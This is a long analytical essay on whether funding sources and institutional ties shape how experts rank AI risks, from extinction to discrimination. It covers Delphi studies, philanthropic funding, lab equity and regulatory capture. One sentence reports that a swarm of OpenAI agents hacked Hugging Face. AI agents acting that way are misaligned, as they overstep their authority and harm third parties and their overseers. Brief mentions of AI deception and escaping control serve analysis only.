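# Whether funding and institutional affiliation predict which AI risks experts rank highest

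## The question, and four ways money and priorities can be linked

People who study AI risks disagree about which ones deserve attention first. Some prioritize existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential. Others prioritize harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination, fraud, surveillance and misinformation. Still others worry most about weapons, or about power concentrating in a few firms. Each camp accuses the others of ranking risks to suit whoever pays them, and part of this dispute can be tested against evidence. An expert's *affiliation* is an employer, a funder, or a formal tie to a company, foundation, agency or campaign. An expert's *risk priority* is how high they rank one AI risk relative to the others. The question is whether affiliation predicts risk priority and, if it does, why.

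### What hangs on a ranking

Money and staff for reducing risk are limited, so organisations have to choose which risks to address. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites ISO 31000, the international standard for risk management, under which organisations rank risks by impact weighted by likelihood and then spend in proportion. A foundation that works this way gives the most money to the risks that someone has ranked highest.

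Legislators also choose which AI risks to prioritise. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), California's SB 53 obliges developers of the most advanced models to assess "catastrophic" risks, defined as those that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish safety frameworks for severe harms such as automated crime and AI-assisted bioweapons. Companies have also written their own frameworks, which name the capabilities that would trigger extra safeguards. The drafters of these rules did not have biased hiring software in mind, though it may break other laws. Research on method involves the same kind of choice. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* itself covers only cyberattacks, mass-casualty weapons and loss of control, and leaves out algorithmic bias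 and job losses.

### Why the ranking falls to experts

Insurers can rank house fires against burst pipes by counting claims, but the records for AI are short and uneven. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) reports Stanford AI Index counts of 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) describes a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits. The order of the risks also depends on what one counts. *Visible to the Court* (2026) compares an incident database with opinions of US federal courts. Discrimination and unequal performance across groups make up about 15% of the incidents, while the nearest category of court opinions accounts for under 5%. Failures and limitations of AI systems themselves make up 26% of the incidents and have no clear counterpart in the opinions.

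Counting also doesn't help estimate the risk of events that have never happened. Loss of control over an AI system is by definition unprecedented, as *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) notes, so first estimates must rely heavily on experts. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission relies on experts in the same way for reactor accidents.

The formal name for this is expert elicitation. Morgan, in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, defines it as seeking carefully reasoned judgements from experts about an uncertain quantity or process in their field, often as probability distributions, and warns against treating it as a cheap substitute for doing the science. The paper behind that talk, *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, distinguishes topics where some people know enough to make informed predictions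 from topics where nobody does. It is not obvious which kind of topic human extinction is.

In a Delphi study, organisers put the same questions to a hand-picked, anonymous group several times and share the answers between rounds, according to *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels* (Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues, 2023). Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, invented the method for military forecasting. Anonymity keeps panellists from deferring to whoever seems most senior. Saeri and colleagues ran a Delphi study on AI in late 2025. In September, 272 experts chose the risks they knew about from a list of 24. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. In October they saw how everyone had answered, along with the anonymised written reasons, and could revise their answers.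 They did the same in November, and 214 of them stayed to the end.

Answers in a Delphi study usually converge. Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, found that a wide first-round spread mostly narrowed in later rounds. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks if the panel leaned one way from the start. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends diverse panels because they average out individual biases, which works when the biases point in different directions. But if most panellists share a bias because the same sort of organisation hired them, averaging preserves it.

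### Priority is not probability

Two people can agree on every probability and still disagree about priorities. Suppose both give a 1% chance to an AI accident that would kill a million people, and both are certain that a more ordinary failure will kill 10,000 if nothing is done. The expected deaths are equal, since 1% of a million is 10,000. One person might still put the accident first because a million deaths at once would overwhelm any response, while the other puts the ordinary failure first because known remedies would prevent it.

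The gap appears in the Delphi study, where "overreliance and unsafe use" came eighth when experts named their top three concerns and twentieth by expected severity. The study's design may explain some of the difference, since experts rated severity only within their own specialities but chose their top concerns from the whole list. Saeri and colleagues also did not ask how easy each risk would be to reduce, which is much of what a grant-maker wants to know.

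In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argue that surveys that ask only for the probability of catastrophe hide how varied and unsure researchers' views are. Their questionnaire asked respondents for the one thing that worries them most. A researcher could answer "5%" to a question about extinction and "misinformation" to theirs without contradiction, so a result from one kind of question does not refute a result from the other.

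### Who pays the people who are asked

In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, 77% of respondents worked for universities or research organisations, and the rest worked in industry or the public sector. Other experts are paid by campaign groups or by frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. Others rely on grants from foundations. The largest philanthropic funder of AI safety work is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025.

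One person can accumulate several of these ties over a career. Someone might write a doctorate on a foundation's fellowship, spend three years at a lab, keep the shares, and move to a government testing institute. A survey that records only current employers would classify this person as "government". The field is also small. In the paper by Jackson and colleagues, the lead author did most of the work at one research centre but lists another as their affiliation. Four of the paper's eleven authors also co-wrote the Delphi study, and many of that study's authors sat on its panel.

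Sponsors can influence the questions a study asks as well as the answers experts give. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the Delphi study and reviewed its design, though the researchers state that it had no influence on how they collected, analysed or reported the data. Governments can also be involved in such studies without paying the experts' salaries. 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of the advisory panel for *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), while the experts who contributed kept full discretion over the content.

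Any of these ties may amount to a conflict of interest. *Combating the Funding Effect in Science* (Krimsky, 2018) quotes a standard definition: a set of conditions in which a secondary interest, such as money, tends to have undue influence on professional judgement about a primary one, such as the validity of research. Because the definition concerns the conditions rather than the outcome, a person can have a conflict of interest and still hold a sound opinion.

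### Four links between affiliation and ranking

If a survey finds that people at one kind of organisation rank extinction higher than people elsewhere do, four processes could explain the result.

In a *selection effect*, people who already hold a view join organisations that share it, or those organisations seek them out. For example, someone who has feared runaway AI since school might turn down a job at a bank to work at an institute founded to prevent it.

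In an *influence effect*, the job, the grant or the social circle changes what the person believes. For example, an engineer with no opinion about extinction risk might join a lab, spend two years among colleagues who often discuss it, and end up ranking it first. The change is not necessarily corrupt, since the colleagues may have had good arguments.

In a *composition effect*, funding changes who can stay in the field and count as an expert, without changing any individual's beliefs. For example, suppose one researcher studies biased hiring software and another, equally able, studies rogue AI. If only the second gets a grant and the first leaves the field, a survey of experts five years later will reach only the second.

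A *speech constraint* changes what people say but not what they believe. The cause may be a contract, a financial stake or fear of reprisal. For example, an employee who privately ranks loss of control over AI as the top risk might tell an interviewer that job losses are the main worry, because the company could cancel the employee's shares.

The composition effect is the least familiar of these, and the best worked example comes from medicine. In *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, Holman and Bruner (2017) describe a class of drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, which many cardiologists believed would prevent heart attacks. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard was cautious and judged the drugs by whether patients died, which takes years to find out. Joel Morganroth judged them by whether the irregular beats stopped, which takes days or weeks. Drug companies funded Morganroth. They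 also funded another researcher, Winkle, but cancelled the contracts after Winkle identified a potential for deadly side effects. Researchers with company money published a great deal, wrote the textbooks and sat on the regulator's advisory panels, and their measure became the field's default. A large trial reported in 1989 that the drugs sharply raised the odds of dying. The drugs are estimated to have killed tens of thousands of people, possibly hundreds of thousands. Holman and Bruner point out that Morganroth held the same views before and after he was funded. The companies had picked people for opinions they already held (selection), and the money then made those people prolific enough to set the standard for everyone else (composition).

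Holman and Bruner built a simulation in which receiving money could not itself bias researchers, even unconsciously. Twenty artificial researchers choose between two treatments, one of which succeeds 50% of the time and the other 45%. They pool results with their neighbours and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Each uses a measurement method biased to some degree towards one treatment or the other. Newcomers copy the method of an established researcher, more often one who runs many trials. A company then pays for extra trials by anyone whose method makes the worse treatment look good enough. With this funding, the community settled on the better treatment less often, and less often still as the funding grew. The effect disappeared when everyone used the same method from the start, because the company then had nobody to favour.

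It is uncertain how far this applies to AI. The drug companies had a product to sell, which a charitable foundation does not. But the model requires only a funder that favours some approaches over others and researchers who disagree about method, and the study of AI risk has both. It has no equivalent of the trial that finally settled the matter in cardiology.

### Predicting and biasing

Employer and ranking can also be correlated when neither affects the other. Training in network security may lead a person both to rank cyberattacks first and to take a job at a defence agency. Access to unreleased models can have a similar effect. An outside tester may be so alarmed by what a new system can do that they both rank extinction higher and join the lab. This explanation fits less well when access comes only with the job, because the job then changes the belief, though through evidence rather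 than pay. Critics and defenders of the labs will describe that influence very differently. Closeness to a technology may also matter, since O'Donovan and colleagues cite work in the sociology of technology which predicts that the people nearest to a technology are less certain about it than those one step removed.

"Affiliation predicts priorities" is the statistical claim that knowing where experts work improves one's guess about how they rank the risks. "Affiliation biases priorities" is the causal claim that the same person, with the same evidence, would have ranked the risks differently if someone else had paid them. In the mid-1980s, social scientists found that the outcomes of drug studies correlated with who had funded them, and many readers took this "funding effect" as proof of bias. *Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Bias Research?* (2012) argues that the correlation has several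 possible causes and that bias should not be the default explanation.

Bias is also possible when affiliation doesn't predict experts' rankings. If every employer in a field influenced its staff in the same way, affiliation would predict nothing, but everyone would still be biased. A panel's overall ranking can also be skewed when none of its members is biased, if selection or composition determined who sits on it.

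None of this shows whether a ranking is right. A foundation that correctly foresaw a danger would fund people who agreed with it, and those people would be right too. The source of the money matters most to readers who cannot check the arguments themselves and have to rely on how many experts agree. Ten experts who reached a view separately each add evidence for it, but if one funder chose all ten because they held that view, their agreement adds little to what the funder already thought.

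There are five positions on which of these processes is at work. Critics of philanthropy say that donors from effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good per unit of money or effort) and longtermism (the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority) made extinction a leading concern by paying for a field to study it. Critics of industry say that AI companies shape which risks their staff and grantees rank highest. Some of the people criticized reply that academics and advocates have incentives too, since focusing on present-day harms helps their careers and brings them grants and audiences. Others complain that national-security sponsors turn AI risk into a race with rival states. The fifth position, which opposes the other four, is that people mostly form their beliefs first and find their jobs afterwards, so critics should address their arguments, not who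 pays them.

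## The case that philanthropic money made extinction risk a priority

In the early 2000s, few people feared that AI might end humanity, and many of them knew each other from web forums and small institutes. Governments now hold summits on the subject. A handful of wealthy donors paid for much of the work done in between, and critics of philanthropy say this money explains how the concern spread from those small groups to governments.

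Donors could have made extinction risk a priority just by changing the mix of experts, if the people they paid now make up a large share of those whom journalists and ministers call. This would not require bribery, or even that anyone changed their mind.

### From shared ideas to donors to a research agenda

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the research institute DAIR, and Émile P. Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, made the best-known version of the charge in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). DAIR's *TESCREAL* page expands the acronym as transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalist ideology, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to enhance human bodies and minds with technology, and extropians were an especially optimistic group of transhumanists in the late 1980s and 1990s. Singularitarians expect machines to overtake human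 intelligence and transform the world soon afterwards. Cosmists hope that intelligence will spread through space. The rationalists are an online community devoted to better reasoning, and several of its early members wrote about the dangers of AI.

Gebru and Torres ask why so many organisations treat artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system more capable than any so far and not limited to one kind of task, as an obvious thing to build. Their answer starts with an idea they find in all seven movements, that technology could create an enormously valuable future in which vast numbers of people live far better lives than ours. On this view, AGI matters more than anything else because it would either bring about that future or permanently prevent it. Some people who believed this were rich or became rich, and they funded organisations that acted on it. Often the same donors backed both building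 AGI and making it safe. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, invested in the labs DeepMind and Anthropic and also funded safety research. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. The money created jobs, and newcomers to the field took "safe AGI" as a given goal, while people harmed by existing systems got less attention.

*The TESCREAL Bundle* recommends that researchers build systems for defined tasks. It argues that engineers can test a system for safety only if they know what it is for, and that nobody can say what AGI is for. Jaiswal (2025), in a summary with the same title, treats this argument as central to the paper.

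Gebru and Torres also trace the seven movements back to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics and argue that its racism, classism and ableism survive among people who build AGI. One link is the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and was president of the British Eugenics Society. This claim could be true without the one about money, and vice versa, though readers often conflate them. An idea's origins are also a poor guide to whether it is right. Francis Galton, Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher were eugenicists who founded much of modern statistics, and nobody rejects significance tests for that reason. The eugenic origins would matter to risk priorities if the old prejudices still affected whose harms researchers notice. Gebru and Torres think they do, but showing this would require evidence about today's researchers.

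Critics of the paper usually reply that the acronym groups together people who oppose each other. Some transhumanists want AI to develop as fast as possible, while many longtermists want governments to stop it. Peter Singer, the moral philosopher who inspired many effective altruists, told the Associated Press that the new AI fortunes were a rare chance to act on extreme poverty (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). Globaia, which publishes notes on the paper, cautions that not everyone associated with these ideologies holds all of these views.

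Gebru and Torres can answer that opponents may share a premise, in this case that AGI will decide humanity's future. That is a fair defence of the intellectual history, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to treat "TESCREAL" as an affiliation, because people under that label rank the risks in opposite ways. The dispute barely affects the funding claim, which is about which donors paid which organisations, regardless of what the donors are called.

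### How a community becomes a field

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024), also published in *First Monday*, makes a similar case without the argument about eugenics. It describes AI safety as an "epistemic community", meaning a group with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge, and identifies four channels through which the community sustains itself and grows. The paper appeared in a special issue on the power to define AI. The issue's editors suggest in their introduction, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what computer scientists can say in their own mainstream publications.

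The first is career advice and web forums. Ahmed and colleagues imagine a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, finds the forums, and decides to spend a career on risks from AI. The student then takes a job building language models at a tech company and reads safety papers from the forums in the evenings. The donors are involved at several points on this path. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* directs newcomers to courses from BlueDot Impact and to 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, and then to the 80,000 Hours job board, because Coefficient's grantees are hiring.

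Forecasting is another channel for philanthropic influence. A forecast gives a risk a date or a probability, which helps a foundation compare it with other causes, such as malaria. Open Philanthropy paid for some expert surveys and also made its own forecasts. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) recalls joining a team there in 2019 whose task was to investigate the beliefs behind the foundation's choice of causes. The team summed up its hypotheses as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad". Critics say the foundation was making the case for its own grants, though the work could also be seen as a funder checking its assumptions and publishing the results for others to challenge, which most foundations don't do. Carlsmith later left to work on the character of Anthropic's models, an example of staff moving from a funder to an AI lab.

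Research papers are another channel, and members post many of them to their own forums. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk built an intellectual world outside the universities, without academia's drawbacks but perhaps also without some of its strengths. The last channel is prize competitions, which let a funder put a question to thousands of people for the price of a few salaries. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, the charitable fund of the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, offered up to $1.5 million for an essay that would change its mind about the probability of an AI catastrophe. Entrants could dispute the fund's estimate, but the prize was for arguments about that probability, not about other AI risks such as fraud.

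Ahmed and colleagues show convincingly that these channels reinforce each other. But they describe a culture, which doesn't show how many people changed their views or what the field would look like without the donors. The channels aren't unique to this field either, since physics also has careers advice, preprints and prizes. The timing also weakens the critics' case. Ahmed and colleagues say that Bankman-Fried's money helped to push these ideas into the mainstream in 2022. But his fund collapsed that November, the same month OpenAI released ChatGPT, and most of the public alarm came afterwards, so ChatGPT alone could have caused it. The critics' best answer is that when reporters and officials suddenly wanted experts, earlier grants had already determined who was available.

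### Fellows in Washington and the "Doomer Industrial Complex"

Politico reported in October 2023 that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy had helped to set up, was paying more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics told Politico that the fellows would draw lawmakers' attention towards remote catastrophes and towards licensing rules that suited the leading labs. In December, Politico reported that staff at RAND, which received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, had helped to draft President Biden's executive order on AI. In April 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer described a pipeline of talent into labs, academia, think tanks and the federal government. Critics have since made similar complaints about donor ties on the UN's AI panel.

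Congressional offices direct the work of the fellows they take on, so the foundation can't dictate a bill. But these offices have few technical staff, and a free expert is hard to refuse. If most of the free experts on AI come from programmes that one donor supports, that donor influences which candidates an office can choose from. Even if every fellow is honest and good at their job, legislators could hear more about engineered pandemics than about automated benefit decisions. Politico's reports show who paid the fellows, but not that offices with a fellow ranked the risks differently from offices without one.

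David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, made a much broader accusation in November 2025. He blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that he said had spent $1 billion of effective altruists' money (Roytburg, 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*). His evidence was that 83% of people in China think AI's benefits outweigh its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. The $1 billion figure came from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher of tech culture who has mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk and calls them a top-down movement rather than a grassroots one.

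The accusation fails on its own terms. China and the United States differ in their press, politics and recent economic growth, among other things, so the gap between the two polls is weak evidence about the influence of American charities. And if donors did pay for a campaign to make the public fear extinction, it didn't work. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who now work on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its potential concerns about AI, below job losses and damage to human relationships, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. The finding is more credible because Seismic would presumably have preferred a different one. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, made the same point to Roytburg, saying that people worry about cheating, bias and their jobs.

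Sacks has financial interests too. Gizmodo's *Silicon Valley Ghouls Melt Down Over Report on David Sacks Business Conflicts* covers the dispute over a New York Times investigation of them. Those interests are a reason to check Sacks's claims, but they don't make the claims false, and the donors' defenders would say the same about the donors. Open Philanthropy replied that AI poses unprecedented risks as well as benefits and that leaders across the political spectrum agree. Those leaders may agree, but the reply doesn't show how they came to. The poll of the public doesn't show this either, because a ranking can spread among a few hundred officials and experts without reaching anyone else.

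### What the totals can show

Weiss-Blatt's totals have grown quickly. Two early totals were $500 million and $883 million. Weiss-Blatt then raised them to about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion in posts on X by adding $665 million that had gone to the Future of Life Institute. In October 2026 Weiss-Blatt's map reached about $2.88 billion, which includes both grants already made and projections. About 71% of it, or roughly $2 billion, comes from Coefficient Giving.

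A figure of that order is plausible. Coefficient Giving says it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and that it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million. About two thirds of the three years' money belongs to 2026, but extinction risk was already a well-known concern by 2023, so this money can't have made it one. If donors made extinction risk a priority, they did it with the much smaller sums they gave in the preceding decade.

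The Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, got a very different total. It put the network's spending at $5.9 billion, with another $37.8 billion in public pledges, according to a New York Post article quoted in Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*. Such totals depend on what counts as extinction work. Epoch AI, for example, has a $68 million grant from Coefficient, but it publishes data on AI progress that people of every opinion use. The same money can also be counted twice, because donors give to funds that pass it on. A new fund, Lightcone Commons, got its first money from Tallinn, from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz (whose fortune funds Coefficient) and from another fund, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*.

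The critics have a stronger argument in the concentration of the funding than in its size. When one funder supplies 71% of the money, a researcher it rejects has few other places to apply. At Coefficient, a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Its staff encourage grantees to ask for more money and consider it part of their job to help create organisations they think should exist. They approved $160 million for one new research organisation, Resolution, and $10 million for a mathematics institute 12 days after the first conversation. This may be good grantmaking if time is short, as they believe, but it also means that a few people's judgement about AI has a large effect on who works in the field. Coefficient's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) conceded part of the point, arguing that a broader base of donors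 would make the field more resilient and let researchers explore more directions.

The donors have far less money than the companies. Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from its stock market flotation in November 2026 and an accompanying private share sale, according to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*. That is about 40 times the total on Weiss-Blatt's map. However, labs spend most of their money on computers rather than lobbying. In electoral politics, the two sides' funding is much closer. Leading the Future, a campaign fund opposed to AI regulation, started with more than $100 million from technology investors and an OpenAI co-founder, but it reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026, while funds that favour AI safety had become a major force, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*.

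The most useful comparison for understanding risk priorities would be between grants for studying extinction and grants for studying present-day harms, but Weiss-Blatt's map covers only the extinction grants. A billion dollars a year is a small sum in the AI industry but a large one for a small research field. It is unclear whether it exceeds the money for research on discrimination or fraud, because nobody has added up the relevant university and government budgets in the same way.

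### Donors who own part of the labs

Some of the donors who pay for warnings about AI also own shares in the companies that build it. Moskovitz was one of Anthropic's earliest investors and sat in on its board without a vote. Early in 2025, he and his wife, Cari Tuna, who give together, moved the stake into a nonprofit so that they would not profit personally, according to a New York Times article reproduced in part in Jacobine (2026), *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. Their spokesman would not say which nonprofit. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, of $124 million, in 2021. He is also the main funder of SaferAI, which rates the safety practices of AI companies, including Anthropic. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* objects to that arrangement, even though SaferAI has downgraded companies.

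It isn't clear how such a stake would bias a donor. It might make a donor favour regulation that small competitors can't afford, or prefer research that helps labs carry on safely to campaigns to stop them. Moskovitz has said publicly that AI is moving too fast and that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down, which a shareholder would not say to raise the share price. The transfer removes the personal profit, but the amount available to give away is still linked to the share price. Coefficient itself holds investments in AI companies, and it has promised future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments to buy mosquito nets, according to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026).

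In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and OpenAI brought in Redwood Research as one of two outside investigators. Coefficient had helped Redwood get started and pays for much of its work. Stan (2026) concludes in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of the labs increasingly depends on what the labs are worth. People in the field also worry about this dependence, though more as a financial problem than an ethical one. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn both have large financial stakes in AI and asks what would happen to the field if the labs lost most of their value.

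Much larger sums may follow. Anthropic's seven founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity, which was worth $112 billion at the flotation price, Pollard reports. Less than 3% of that pledge would exceed the total on Weiss-Blatt's map. The company also plans to put another 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. It matches gifts of stock from its 5,300 employees, though many of them can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy (Smith 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*).

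Nobody knows how much of this money will go to AI safety. Some employees care more about other causes. Fortune (2026) reports that a fundraising campaign for farm animals, whose organisers also held dinners at AI companies, raised $2.3 million. But if even a modest share goes to research on AI risk, "philanthropy" and "industry" will be hard to separate as affiliations in surveys, because a researcher at an independent institute could be funded by Anthropic shares without ever having worked there.

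### Which replies meet the funding claim

Defenders of the donors often point out that the ideas are older than the grants. Alan Turing speculated in 1951 that machines would eventually take control, and the statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" would be humanity's last invention, provided it stayed docile enough to control. Ahmed and colleagues themselves date the modern community to the early 2000s, and Open Philanthropy started giving a decade later. This history shows that donors didn't invent the fear, but it does little to rebut the claim that they raised its rank, because a composition effect, as with the heart drugs, starts with people who already hold the view.

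Another defence, that the donors support many causes and so are not fixated on AI, does not address the critics' concern about the donors' share of AI safety funding. Coefficient has given away more than $8 billion since 2014, much of it for health and animal welfare. It has also promised $4.5 billion for 2026 to 2028 to charities recommended by GiveWell, an evaluator of global health programmes (Reid, 2026, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*). But a foundation could spend a tenth of its money on a small field and still supply most of that field's funding.

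The donors also pay people who disagree with them. After the FTX fund collapsed, Open Philanthropy ran an essay contest of its own and in 2023 awarded $225,000. One of the two top prizes went to economists who argued that financial markets do not expect transformative AI soon, and the other to a researcher who criticized a popular argument that AI systems will suddenly escape control. Another winner put the chance of one much-feared kind of AI deception below 1%. The contest counts against the cruder forms of the charge, in which donors fund only people who agree with them. But the winning essays were all about how likely an AI catastrophe is and when it might come. The critics disagree with the donors about whether problems such as discrimination in hiring deserve the money more, and an essay arguing that they do could not have won.

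The most serious objection is that some scientists reached the same conclusion without these donors' money. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, worked for Google until he resigned in 2023 to speak freely about the danger. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer, had spent decades at a university in Montreal before he began warning about it the same year. Effective altruist grants don't explain their careers, so at least some eminent people rank extinction risk high for other reasons. The donors did help publicise their views. Both signed the best-known public statement on extinction risk, which came from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit with Open Philanthropy funding, and Bengio has since founded an organisation that takes money from several of the same donors.

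Two famous cases can't show how common such people are. If researchers who never had a grant, fellowship or job from this network rank extinction about as high as those who did, the donors have mostly amplified a view that experts would have held anyway. A large gap would fit the critics' account, but it would fit a pure selection effect just as well.

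## The case that AI companies shape which risks their staff and grantees rank highest

AI companies employ a large share of the people who study AI, and much of the rest of the field depends on them for models, data and computing power. Critics say companies use this position to shape which risks people worry about, but disagree about how. Some say companies play down risks to avoid regulation. Others say companies play up distant catastrophe, either to advertise how powerful their products are or to bring in rules that would burden smaller rivals. Still others say companies steer research towards problems with technical fixes and away from labour, market power and environmental cost.

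These accusations predict different rankings. If companies play up catastrophe, their staff should rank extinction or loss of control first. If companies steer research towards technical fixes, their staff and grantees should rank problems engineers can work on, from biased outputs to hidden goals in a model, above mass unemployment. The accusation that companies play down risks is harder to translate into a ranking, because playing down every risk equally would leave the order unchanged. But companies have more reason to play down the harms of ordinary use, such as addictive chatbots and copied books, because users and publishers can already sue over them, whereas a company can blame criminal misuse on the criminal. So company staff should rank criminal misuse high and the harms of ordinary use low.

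### Playing risks down to avoid regulation

Rules cost companies money and delay their products. Companies also know far more about their systems than officials do. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn for help to the dominant technology companies, which have an interest in the answer. Critics fear that the outcome will be *regulatory capture*. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines this as a policy that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers, so persuading a government to adopt a good policy does not count as capture.

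Early in 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with congressional staff, academics, think-tank researchers and grantmakers, none of whom worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. Most interviewees feared that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none, though most did not think that industry had already captured US policy. In 15 of the interviews, experts mentioned agenda-setting, which means influencing what policymakers discuss. One described workshops where companies frame the question of which AI harms matter. Another said that executives dismiss outside experts as out of date and promote "builders" who supposedly understand AI too well to be afraid of it. These two accounts are the study's closest evidence on how experts rank risks. The study itself came from RAND, whose donors included Open Philanthropy.

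In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues searched 100 news articles about the negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 cases that fitted known patterns of corporate capture. The most common kinds were narratives such as "regulation stifles innovation", and breaches or contentious readings of laws on competition, privacy, copyright and labour. This is good evidence that companies resist regulation, but weaker evidence about how people rank risks, because somebody can believe that regulation stifles innovation and still rank extinction first.

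Other evidence comes closer to the predicted ranking. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) observes that when AI companies disclose risks, they write almost exclusively about malicious use and ignore commercial uses that may do as much harm. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) cites leaked documents in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" and to consult policy and public relations staff about research on certain topics. Those instructions, however, would restrict what scientists say rather than change which risks they rank highest.

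### Playing up catastrophe to advertise or to burden rivals

An AI powerful enough to overthrow humanity would presumably also be useful to customers, so a warning about AI can also advertise it. Sceptics made this argument in 2019, when OpenAI held back the full version of its text generator GPT-2 for fear of misuse, and again in 2023, when the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the statement on extinction risk. The main evidence that companies give these warnings to promote their products is that doing so would serve their interests, and even that is debatable, since the same warnings attract regulators and put off cautious customers.

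Torres, one of the industry's fiercest critics, told Tech Policy Press that the profit motive explains half or less of what AI companies do. On this account, DeepMind's founders started the company because they already held the beliefs about AGI that Gebru and Torres describe. If so, they held their view of the risk before they had anything to sell.

The claim about rivals rests on the economist George Stigler's 1971 argument that established firms often welcome regulation because it keeps newcomers out. If a mandatory safety test cost $20 million, a company that spends billions on training could easily pay for it, but a start-up with $15 million could not. A former congressional staffer described a subtler version to Wei and colleagues, in which large companies get their existing practices written into law so that only their competitors have to spend more. Critics often cite Sam Altman,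 OpenAI's chief executive, who asked the US Senate in May 2023 for an agency to license the most powerful models.

But only three of the 17 interviews discussed whether companies use AI policy against competitors, and two of those three experts doubted that they do. One said that AI companies weren't seeking regulatory protection because they had not yet built successful businesses, which is no longer true. The other said that regulatory barriers are irrelevant when a single training run costs a billion dollars, presumably because the price keeps newcomers out anyway. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that large technology firms have often exploited existing rules instead of seeking new ones. Companies' conduct in Europe also fits poorly with an attempt to hold back competitors. One of the experts said that companies had tried to raise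 the amount of computing power above which the AI Act treats a model as advanced. A higher threshold exempts more small developers, so a company that wanted to burden them would have asked for a lower one.

### Accusations that fit almost any statement

In May 2025 Altman told the Senate that it would be disastrous to make companies get government approval before releasing models. A critic can describe his 2023 testimony as a bid to shut out rivals and his 2025 testimony as a bid to escape regulation. The same reasoning can be used to attribute any company's assessment of a risk to self-interest, by treating a low assessment as concealment and a high one as advertising.

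Companies also use these arguments on each other. *Reverse regulatory capture*, a LessWrong forum post, applies its title to industry interests that complain of regulatory capture in order to oppose regulation. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some of these complaints. Their examples include the investor Marc Andreessen and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, which released its models openly and had reason to fear a licensing scheme.

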